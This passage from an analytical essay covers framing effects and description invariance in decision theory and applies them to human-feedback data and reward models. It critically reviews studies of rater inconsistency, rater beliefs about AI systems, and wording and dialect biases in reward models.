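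Broome's solution is to treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may treat his two ways of staying at home as different outcomes if one really is cowardly and cowardice is worth avoiding, but not just because the alternatives had different names.

The patient could say that the word "die" distresses her, and distress is a reasonable thing to avoid. But the lung-cancer experiment described both treatments in the same frame. If the words cause the same distress whichever treatment she picks, her utility is *v*(*o*) + *w*(*f*), where *v* is the value of the treatment and *w* the effect of the wording. The difference between the treatments is then

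$$u(S,f) - u(R,f) = v(S) - v(R)$$

under either frame, so the wording can't change her choice. She would have to claim something more specific, for example that after reading "10 die" she would go into surgery terrified, but could face radiation calmly. Some patients could truthfully say this. A physician who reads the figures to choose for an unconscious patient could not.

Broome's requirement therefore prevents people from making every choice count as rational just by distinguishing outcomes more finely, since they have to name a difference and it may not justify what they did. But the requirement needs a standard for which differences matter, and consistency alone doesn't provide one. Broome used this against the view, named after David Hume, that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*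 (2018) defends that view. According to the essay, standard decision theory already assumes that the statement of a decision problem includes everything relevant, so theorists need a separate account of when such a statement is legitimate. On either view, someone has to judge which features of a situation matter before using invariance to tell mistakes from reasonable choices.

### Keeping two frames in mind

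Each defence so far has relied on a difference between the two cases. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a person can rationally value one outcome differently under two frames even when she knows it is the same outcome. His example is Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play can get his fleet to sail only by sacrificing his daughter. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess's will to failing his fleet, and he prefers failing his fleet to murdering his daughter. He knows that following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

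Bermúdez thinks it is reasonable to care how an outcome is described, because people see reasons for and against an act only under some description of it, and a complicated act needs more than one. Someone who thought of a sacrifice only as obedience, for example, would miss something important. He doesn't extend this defence to the classic framing experiments, in which people usually fail to notice that the descriptions are equivalent.

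He also argues that frames can help with self-control. Someone at a party may prefer another drink to a clear head tomorrow, but prefer having resisted temptation to another drink. He cites a 1975 experiment in which children could eat one treat straight away or wait for a larger reward. Children encouraged to think of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" waited 13 minutes on average, and those who thought of them as "yummy and chewy" waited 5. The first description helped the children wait, but that doesn't mean they valued the same outcome in two incompatible ways.

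A simpler explanation of Agamemnon's predicament is that he cares about both his daughter and his duty and hasn't decided which matters more. This explanation doesn't require him to have preferences about descriptions. Even if he needed both frames to see all the reasons, he can weigh those reasons together once he has seen them. Likewise, the drinker's pride in resisting is a further good that Broome's requirement would allow her to count. Bermúdez makes a good case for thinking about a hard choice under several descriptions, but a weaker one for letting the final choice depend on which description comes to mind.

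### Looking for the preference underneath

Economists face a practical version of this problem when they evaluate policies. They usually count people as better off when they get what they prefer, but that test doesn't help if the preference changes with the wording.

Infante and colleagues review a proposal that Bernheim and Rangel made in 2007 and 2009, which separates the options a person chooses between from "ancillary conditions", such as wording or layout, that affect her choice but seem irrelevant to her welfare. If a patient chooses surgery under every wording, the economist ranks surgery above radiation, but if her choice changes with the wording, the economist doesn't rank them. To leave fewer options unranked, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices people made when something impaired their attention or understanding. If a patient switched from surgery to radiation because she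 misread the mortality figures, they would discard her choice of radiation and rank surgery higher. If she understood both wordings, they would keep both choices and the treatments would stay unranked.

Other economists fill the gaps with a model. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker imagine a physician who has to choose for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's earlier, inconsistent answers about hypothetical treatments. They would fit a model to those answers that allows for distorted probabilities and an exaggerated dislike of losses. They would then remove both and let the physician use the remaining model to choose.

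Infante and colleagues call such methods preference purification. They object that these methods assume an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychology, and that nobody has explained how this agent reasons. They imagine a man called Joe who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is nearer the front, and then suppose he has perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. Joe now knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he makes no reasoning error by taking whichever is in front. Correcting all of Joe's mistakes may therefore leave the framing effect in place.

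They accept that some choices are simply mistakes, such as paying more for the same electricity. The students' $10 loss is also a mistake, but the lung-cancer choice isn't, because reasonable patients can differ over how to weigh the early risk of surgery against its long-term advantage.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without an inner agent by relying on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she arrived at them. This deals with the psychological objection, but Joe's attitudes would fit together equally well if he always preferred cake or always preferred fruit. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* describes the underlying choice as one between insisting that welfare doesn't depend on context and treating the consumer as sovereign. It is hard to do both when people's choices depend on context.

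Infante and colleagues suggest that economists should claim less. A physician may still need to turn a patient's conflicting answers into a consistent model to decide, but she should describe the result as her own simplification, not as what the patient wanted all along.

### Showing people both descriptions

A more direct way to find out whether someone stands by choices that changed with the framing is to show her both descriptions, make sure she knows they are equivalent, and ask whether she still wants to choose differently. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) use a similar idea to define invariance, which they apply to versions of a problem that people recognise as equivalent when they see them together.

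Kahneman and Tversky report that many people give conflicting answers to the disease problem even when they answer both versions within a few minutes. People are typically puzzled when the conflict is pointed out. After rereading the problems, they still want the certain option when outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as lives lost, but they also want to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky don't say how many people reacted this way. They compare the effect to a visual illusion, which persists after the viewer knows the truth. A 1999 study by Bernstein, Chapman and Elstein suggests that showing both frames at once can weaken framing effects.

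When the statistician Leonard Savage first saw Allais's two choices, he gave the usual answers, which contradicted his own theory. He then rewrote all four options as prizes on a hundred numbered lottery tickets. In each choice, 89 tickets paid the same whichever option he picked, and the other 11 offered him the same decision both times. He concluded that he had made an error and reversed his second answer. As Infante and colleagues point out, reversing the first would also have made his answers consistent. He decided which one to reverse by considering what he preferred in another version of the problem.

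People can also reject an influence once they notice it, if they have a reason to. In the maths experiment, the framing effect was 22 percentage points among participants who named the sentences about girls and boys as an influence, and 42 among the others. Holmes and colleagues found no such reduction when the sentences were about groups with no stereotype attached. However, each participant saw only one wording, and those who named the sentences may have differed from the others in other ways.

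If framing still influences someone but she wishes it didn't, that is a good reason not to treat its influence as one of her values. If she knows that two descriptions are equivalent and calmly stands by her different responses, it is harder to call her confused. She might still be wrong, since people can defend a habit as firmly as a principle, and Broome would ask her what difference justifies those responses.

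The test can also make a sensible response look like a mistake. A patient might reasonably take "10 die" as a warning because the doctor chose to put it that way. If the doctor gives her both sentences, she no longer has that reason to see a warning, so her reluctance may disappear, just as it would if she had been confused. To find out which happened, someone would have to ask her what she thought the doctor meant.

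When the difference does disappear, the test doesn't show which of the original choices was better. There also isn't always a neutral description to use instead. Kahneman and Tversky ask whether people should judge a public health policy by its effect on all deaths, on deaths from disease, or on deaths from the one disease it targets. Invariance requires the same decision under all three descriptions, but it doesn't determine what that decision should be.

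## Does human feedback record real preferences about wording?

Showing people both descriptions of a choice takes time, and developers who collect feedback for chatbots rarely do it. A rater usually sees each item only once. If she prefers the sentence about survival to the one about mortality, she may be expressing a lasting view, a view she formed while reading, or no view at all.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Later researchers suggested that people without an opinion often answer anyway, to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. They call such an answer a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF data contain many non-attitudes, and that developers have refined how they combine ratings without first checking whether the ratings express preferences.

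### Four kinds of answer

They sort ratings into four types. A non-attitude carries no information about the rater's values, so they would discard it or give it little weight. A constructed preference carries some information, because it shows what the rater found important at that moment. It may change when something else catches her attention. A measurement artefact comes from the rating process, such as when someone misreads the scale. A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes, even if she hasn't fully made up her mind.

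To tell these apart, they rely mainly on a broader version of description invariance. Someone with a genuine preference should give similar ratings when the wording, the timing or the order of the options changes. A single rating can't show whether a person would pass this test, and even raters who pass may interpret the same word differently. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, their disagreement can look like a difference in values when it comes from how they read the word.

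### Identical replies, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. One was *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical replies, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. They classified each case themselves.

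| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a user's political statement | 63, 85 |

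The words were the same each time, so these cases show unstable scores rather than a framing effect. They also don't show how common instability is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. In the broader set of 683 similar pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. But only 65 of those 136 had both the same prompt and the same reply, and different replies may deserve different scores.

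Some of the 44 cases may not involve a change of mind either. After the opening turn of a conversation, PRISM participants rated two replies from the same model side by side, and a model can produce the same reply twice. One person gave scores of 100 and 50 to identical replies that mentioned investment tips from earlier in the conversation. Replies that specific were probably shown side by side. Four of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, so if the slider started in the middle, people may sometimes have left it untouched.

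The labels in the table also depend heavily on the topic. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges count as non-attitudes, because Ghafouri and colleagues couldn't think of any preference a person might have about them. This judgement about greetings isn't evidence about the rater, who might have liked a reply the first time and found it tiresome by the third.

### The same request in other words

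The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), is more relevant to wording. It contains 100 Americans' ratings of how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. No one rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings to look for prompts with similar meanings. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. The search found seven pairs, and one researcher judged three of them equivalent.

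| Subject of the pair | Average harm ratings | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Overall, 16.7% of the comparisons differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0.

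The reactor prompts may not be equivalent. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", which sounds like sabotage. The other asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns, which could come from a reckless operator trying to meet a target. The way Li and colleagues made their prompts adds to the doubt, because they had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. If two similar prompts came from the same starting prompt, the model had written them to differ in harm.

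The 16.7% also needs a baseline. Some people would probably differ by more than 30 points after reading the same prompt twice, and PluriHarms can't show how many. In the app pair, more than a fifth of people gave the two prompts very different ratings, yet the averages were almost equal. Either the wording raised some people's ratings and lowered others', or much of the difference was noise. The average shifted clearly only in the reactor pair, and those prompts may not mean the same thing.

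In the four remaining pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues thought one prompt was clearly more harmful. In 8% of comparisons, people rated the supposedly milder prompt more harmful by over 15 points. The researchers interpret this as a sign of non-attitudes, reasoning that no coherent values would produce it. That is plausible for a rater who scored a description of children tormenting a cat at 100 and a more graphic version at 6. It is less plausible for two questions about self-injury, one of which adds that the user wants to understand the risks in order to avoid them. A rater who has seen people use such reassurances to get round a chatbot's safeguards could sensibly trust that version less.

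Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own small survey, which adds little to the case. It had 15 participants and two reworded pairs. One pair showed a significant difference (p = 0.025), and two participants changed at least one rating by 15 points or more.

### What filtering would change

They report that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five raters, as a developer on a budget might use, and counted a prompt as harmful when most of the panel rated it above 50. In an appendix, they compare these verdicts with those of panels drawn from all raters. Panels from the more consistent half of raters changed 17 verdicts, and panels from the less consistent half changed 11. The 17 changes are about 11% of the 150 prompts, and only the two counts together come close to 18.6%.

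The measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. Since nobody rated a prompt twice, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or harm to children. For rater *a* and theme *t* they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance in a random group of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

A low value means that the person gave similar ratings to prompts on the same theme, but Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts of very different severity. The formula would therefore rank a rater who gives every prompt about children 95 as more consistent than a careful rater who gives an innocent question about school 10 and a dangerous one 95.

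That could explain why raters below the median for inconsistency gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive. They may be right, but people who treat a whole theme as dangerous would produce the same pattern. Keeping these people's ratings while removing those of inconsistent raters could make a chatbot refuse harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

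### Inattention and noise

A simpler explanation is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with an item's content and wording. But this variation doesn't rule out inattention, because people probably read a greeting like "Hi there!" less carefully than a question about slavery, and can do so even if they pass every check.

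Another objection is that statisticians already know how to handle noisy raters. They can give each rater and item its own error rate, or treat someone who picks A over B 75% of the time as having a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. But they argue that developers should drop answers that give no information about values and investigate answers that depend on the wording, while a single noise model treats the two as different amounts of the same problem.

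They are right that the difference matters, but repeating questions may not reveal it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 10 people compare pairs of chatbot responses and repeat the task three days later. Across 75 comparisons, they preferred the same response both times in 68%. Suppose they had a settled preference in every comparison, but each answer misreported it one time in five. They would agree with themselves

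$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$$

of the time. Now suppose they had a settled preference, which they always reported correctly, in only 36% of comparisons and tossed a coin in the rest. The agreement rate would be

$$0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 68\%$$

A third round wouldn't help distinguish the two accounts, because both predict three matching answers 52% of the time. With four rounds, they predict four matching answers 41% and 44% of the time, so a researcher would still need a lot of data to tell them apart.

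Some tastes in wording seem fairly stable. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether a contrast phrase common in research papers was annoying. When they unknowingly saw 80 items again, one gave 61 of them the same label as before, and the other 67. Both found few items annoying, which makes matching labels more likely by chance, but there is no sign that their irritation was random.

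### What raters believe about the system

A rater with stable values can also change her answer because her beliefs about the AI's abilities change. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, but if it sometimes swerves, a rater who rewards that route may be training it to drive off the edge.

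They model the rater's choice between two clips of behaviour, *X* and *Y*, as

$$P(X \text{ preferred to } Y) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[S_b(X) - S_b(Y)]\big)$$

The function σ is the same as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and α measures how reliably the rater picks the clip she considers better. *S*_b adds up how much each action gains or loses compared with the agent's usual behaviour, assuming the agent then carries on as the rater believes it will. In a simple version, a safe action is worth 0, and a risky one leads to a decision that gains the agent 10 if it decides correctly and loses it 10 otherwise. Two raters who want the same thing can disagree about which action is better because they expect different decisions from the agent. A rater who thinks the agent will decide correctly 90% of the time values the risky action at 9 − 1 = 8 and prefers it. One who puts the chance at 30% values it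 at 3 − 7 = −4 and prefers the safe action.

The best belief for a rater to hold about the agent is the one that leads to the best agent after training, even if that belief is that the agent will make mistakes. For a simple kind of agent, Dandekar and colleagues prove that if a rater misjudges the value of an action by δ, the trained agent's expected return falls short by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 can lower the expected return by up to 10.

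In simulations of an agent crossing a grid near cliffs, the agent usually did best when the simulated rater had accurate beliefs about how it moved. When the agent moved at random half the time, its average return was −7.4 if the rater knew this and −8.5 if the rater assumed no random moves. But when it moved at random only 10% of the time, its average return was higher if the rater assumed no random moves (3.1) than if the rater knew the true rate (1.5).

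One experiment tested whether real people's preferences depend on how well they believe a simulated car can drive. Some participants watched a video of the car driving well, others watched it drift and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, all of them legal. People who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the control group.

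The analysis used 138 of the original 259 participants, and only the answers they were extremely confident about. Besides lowering people's opinion of the car, the crash video may have reminded them that crashes are terrible, leading them to form a more cautious preference on the spot. Participants' written comments, as scored by GPT-4, did rate the car's skills lower after the crash video, but that doesn't rule out a change in their preferences.

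Dandekar and colleagues advise developers to tell raters about a system's known limitations. They also suggest collecting feedback in rounds and showing raters the latest version before each one, so that their beliefs about the system stay current as it is trained. A chatbot's wording may complicate this because it affects how competent the system seems. Raters may prefer a confident reply to one that opens with "I think" because they take the phrase as a sign that the answer is wrong.

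### Crediting the belief instead of the behaviour

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to learn from feedback based on mistaken beliefs. They start from a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave it credit when the hand was only in front of the ball. If a learning algorithm accounted for the evaluators' belief that the hand had grasped the ball, it could infer that they valued grasping and reward actual grasps instead.

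In their model, people evaluate behaviour by its features, such as whether code is valid or a story is scary. *R*_ω is how much the person values feature ω, λ_ω is how much of it the behaviour really has, and ε_ω is how much the person believes it has. Then

$$\text{true value} = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega R_\omega, \qquad \text{rating} = \sum_\omega \varepsilon_\omega R_\omega$$

Suppose a rater scores two replies that give the same correct answer. She gives 80 to the one that states it confidently and 60 to the one that says "I think". She may believe both are correct, and value correctness at 60 points and a confident tone at 20. Or she may value correctness at 80 and tone at nothing, but be sure of the confident reply and think the hedged one is only 75% likely to be right. A developer should reward the confident tone only in the first case, but the scores are the same in both. Telling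 her that both replies are correct would show which explanation is right, because the 20-point gap would remain if she likes the tone and disappear if she had only doubted the hedged answer.

A learner that knows what the rater believes can still be unsure what the rater values. Lang and Forré describe this ambiguity exactly. If some change to the values *R* leaves every rating the same, the learner can't rule that change out from the ratings. Suppose a programmer rates four blocks of code and never notices a security flaw in any of them. The learner can't tell from her ratings how she values security flaws, and could even conclude that she likes them.

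Adding one block in which she does notice a flaw solves the problem. Suppose this block has the same features as one whose flaw she missed. She scores the two differently, and the difference shows how much she thinks a flaw matters. This pair is the most informative in the data for a learner with the right model of her beliefs, although a consistency check would flag her as unreliable on it.

This is a theoretical result, with no experiment. The exact model requires a list of the features people care about, which nobody has, let alone a list of their beliefs about each response. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can and adds no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models. As with norms, the learner would need separate evidence about beliefs, because otherwise it could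 explain any rating by assuming the rater held a suitable belief.

### Four readings of one pair

The person who gave the reactor prompts 100 and 0 may have known nothing about reactors and picked the numbers arbitrarily. She may have formed a preference on the spot because she noticed "alarms" in one prompt and "power output" in the other. The phrase "ignoring alarms" may have reminded her of a norm against disabling safety equipment, which she shares with most people she knows. She may also have imagined a saboteur writing one prompt and an engineer writing the other, or thought that a chatbot could give useful help with only one of them.

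Ghafouri and colleagues classify this pair as a constructed preference. Their scheme has no separate category for norms or for beliefs about the user and the system, because it counts a preference as genuine only if it stays the same when the wording changes. Someone who cares about a norm that the words invoke would fail that test without being confused. A developer who filtered out her ratings would lose information needed to train an AI system on norms.

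The readings do make different predictions:

| Why her scores differ | If she rates the same prompt again | If she sees both prompts together |
|---|---|---|
| She has no opinion | Her score changes about as much as it did between prompts | She has no firm reason to rank either one higher |
| She built a preference on the spot | Her score stays close if the same words catch her eye | She often wants to bring the scores together |
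| The words call up a norm | Her score stays close | She may keep the gap and cite the norm |
| She has different beliefs about the user or system | Her score stays close while her beliefs do | She may keep the gap until she learns the facts |

### Collecting data that can tell them apart

The cheapest first step is to repeat items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, a 5% repeat rate adds $250. The repeats would show how much ratings vary when the prompt stays the same, a baseline that PluriHarms lacks. If 12% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart to an unchanged prompt and 17% did so for a reworded one, the wording would account for about five of those 17 percentage points. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how similar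 people find pairs of responses, also included pairs of identical texts. In a preference study, such pairs would show how often raters prefer one of two identical replies.

Paraphrases take more work because someone has to check that they are equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues offer "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "How dangerous is this prompt?" as a valid pair, but a cruel joke can be harmful without being dangerous. Using several paraphrases of each item, rather than two, helps researchers see whether one phrase, such as "ignoring alarms", is responsible for a difference in ratings. Some raters also need to see more than one version. If each person sees only one, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest by default, researchers can measure how far the average moves but can't identify which raters are inconsistent.

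Later, those raters should see the versions side by side and explain any remaining gap in their ratings, though they could defend it by citing either a norm or a belief. To check for norms, researchers can ask a different group how most people would judge each version, as economists do with the dictator game. To check for beliefs, they can ask raters who they think would send such a prompt, what the chatbot would reply and how likely the reply is to be right. Better still, they can tell a random half of the raters the answers to these questions and see whether the gap closes.

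A developer who can't afford any of this could ask people how strongly they prefer the response they chose. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called a response "much better" chose the same response again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better", so the paper tested its models only on the strong preferences. This shortcut is risky for wording because many people's tastes in phrasing are probably mild but real, and a filter on strength would discard them along with the random choices.

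## What do reward models reward in wording?

Training a reward model combines everything that made raters favour a response, including its wording, into a single score. Suppose raters compare two replies to the user who is panicking about a presentation, and both give the same accurate advice, one warmly and one bluntly. If 70% of raters pick the warm reply, the Bradley-Terry formula scores it higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, the same gap as for the survival sentence. These figures are invented, but any consistent preference among raters would affect the scores in the same way.

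Now add a third reply, which is also blunt but gives better advice. Raters pick it over the other blunt reply 62% of the time, a lead of 0.5. Its predicted chance of beating the warm reply is then

$$\sigma(0.5 - 0.85) \approx 41\%$$

Training can widen this disadvantage. If a chatbot gives these two replies equally often before training, it gives the better advice about 3% of the time after training with a drift penalty of 0.1.

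The predicted 41% could be wrong. If raters used warmth only to break ties between replies with the same advice, they would pick the better advice over the warm reply 62% of the time, as they did over the blunt one. No three scores can fit all these choices, because the score gaps within the first two pairs determine the gap within the third. If the developer never asked raters to compare warmth with better advice, the developer couldn't detect the mistake from the data.

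The 0.85 also does not show whether raters valued warmth, believed that people expect kindness towards someone who is panicking, or noticed the tone only because the replies were otherwise the same. A developer might accept slightly worse advice in return for warmth that users value, but would have no reason to do so for warmth that raters only noticed.

### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested which words ten open reward models favour. The models were built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama language models and ranked high on RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words, word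 fragments and symbols from which language models build text. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 of them and Llama 3's has about 128,000.

Two reward models from the same developer produced quite different rankings. The one built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" highest, while the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" highest. The Gemma model's lowest-ranked items were mostly slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model's were mostly fragments of computer code.

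Christian and colleagues then changed "greatest" to "worst". With "greatest", scores differed more among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models. With "worst", the pattern reversed on average, though only five models individually showed the reversal. The researchers compare this to people choosing between holidays, who pay more attention to good features when asked which they prefer and to bad features when asked which to cancel.

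The comparison is loose, because the "greatest" and "worst" prompts have different correct answers, whereas the two holiday questions lead to the same decision. A reward model that scored words identically under both prompts would be useless. More interestingly, the two sets of scores were not mirror images, since many tokens scored badly under both prompts and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well under both. Christian and colleagues suspect that asking raters only which response is better teaches reward models too little about differences among bad responses, which matter most for safety training. They did not test this by training a model on answers to "which is worse?".

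Christian and colleagues also found that reward models tended to score common words higher. With "best" in the prompt, more frequent English words scored higher in all ten models, compared with eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words tend to be common, which could explain part of the effect. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". The effect is therefore less general than it first appears, but where it exists, it could push a chatbot towards familiar phrasing that no rater had asked for.

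The most worrying results concern names for groups of people. "Blacks" and "homosexuals" were among the lowest-scoring answers to the "greatest" question, below thousands of other words that made no more sense as answers. In a search for short sequences of tokens with extreme scores, "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and "worst" questions. That suggests a penalty on the word itself, whatever the question.

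Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with human choices from a website where 12,515 visitors had chosen between pairs of things, people and ideas from Wikipedia. Out of more than 7,000 items, "Black people" ranked about 203rd among visitors but 6,591st on average across the reward models. The visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the reward models did not, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the sample.

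One possible explanation is that raters often rejected responses that mentioned these groups because the responses were hateful. A reward model trained on their choices could then have learned to penalise the groups' names as well as the hatred. Christian and colleagues could not confirm this because the developers had documented their training data poorly. If this explanation is right, the penalty comes from human judgements but does not reflect what the raters wanted.

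### Word preferences from the base model

Some of a reward model's preferences in wording may come from pretraining rather than from raters. A reward model usually starts out as a language model, which already makes some words more likely than others. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these tendencies survive training on human preferences.

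They used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. They scored these words with the same ten reward models under 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for something good and half for something bad. When the prompt asked for something good, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for something bad, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

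The same split appeared in the underlying language models before anyone had trained them on preferences. Christian and colleagues also worked out what reward would turn one language model into the other. In the notation used earlier for training with a drift penalty, the reward that turns model π₁ into model π₂ is

$$r(x, y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where *c*(*x*) depends only on the prompt. An answer that π₂ gives more often than π₁ therefore has a higher reward. To stop extremely rare tokens from dominating the results, they weighted each token by how often the two models would produce it. For turning a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, the highest-scoring answer to the "greatest thing" prompt was "Freedom". Apart from a formatting mark, the lowest was "Love". "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models that they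 tried, and the gap generally grew with model size.

To find out how much preference data it takes to remove this difference, they trained pairs of reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, on the same data with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed the difference. Even with that much data, reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese family of language models, still differed from both of the others on these words.

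Christian and colleagues also looked at two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. A large gap remained, but the training method was designed to preserve the original model's ability to write and may also have preserved its word preferences. The amount of data is therefore not the only factor.

These experiments used one-word answers, which few people want from a chatbot. But the experiments held the raters' choices fixed and changed only the base model, which is the right way to find out where a preference comes from. Developers, and researchers who use reward scores as evidence of human taste, can't assume from a high score for "freedom" that raters like the word.

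### Changes in wording that should not matter

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) measures how often harmless edits change a reward model's rankings. It alters RewardBench items in 28 ways, such as adding quotation marks, introducing typos, or paraphrasing the prompt and both responses. The better response should still rank higher after each edit, even if both responses become less pleasant to read. Testing rankings rather than scores is sensible, because a reward model may reasonably give a badly formatted reply a lower score.

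Wu and colleagues changed the items used to test ten leading reward models. All ten lost accuracy, and some changes pushed them below the 50% they would have reached by guessing. In the original maths items, every correct response had its answer in a box, and every incorrect one had it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, because it had relied partly on the box to identify correct answers.

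Paraphrasing lowered accuracy less than most other changes did. In a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the usual way, paraphrases lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of question. The other changes lowered it by 9 to 22 points on average, but they included tricks such as adding the comment "bad" to each line of correct code, so the larger figures are too high to use as estimates of the effect of ordinary differences in phrasing. Even the paraphrase figures may be slightly too high, since a language model wrote the paraphrases and may sometimes have changed the meaning.

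The problem is easier to isolate when a reward model judges physical behaviour, because the outcome isn't made of words. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, gave AI models recordings of robots and asked how far each robot had got towards its goal. They reworded the goal without changing the recording, for instance from "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". Three AI models checked every rewording and rejected any that seemed to change the meaning.

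Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 61% of recordings as both a failure and a success when the rewordings switched between describing an action and describing its result. Each recording had about nine rewordings on average, which allowed many chances for a contradiction, but about a quarter of individual rewordings still reversed the model's original verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave contradictory verdicts on 16% of recordings, and two smaller models trained specifically to judge robots did so on 9% and 11%. Newer general models may do better, but size alone did not reliably make the models in this study more consistent.

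Dialect is a harder case because it can affect both how well a reward model judges content and which style it favours. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 RewardBench items, using software to translate them from mainstream American English into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. Every model was less accurate on the translated items, by about four percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. When the user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model scored a refusal above a made-up PIN. It scored the PIN higher when the user asked "What my partner iPhone PIN?", a reversal that no plausible preference about dialect justifies.

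All 17 models also gave higher scores to the mainstream version of a response than to its machine translation into African American Language. The translation software may be partly responsible, since speakers of the dialect rated the naturalness of its output at only about three out of five. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models favoured mainstream English and nine favoured African American Language, mostly by small margins. There is therefore only weak evidence that these models penalise the dialect wherever it appears.

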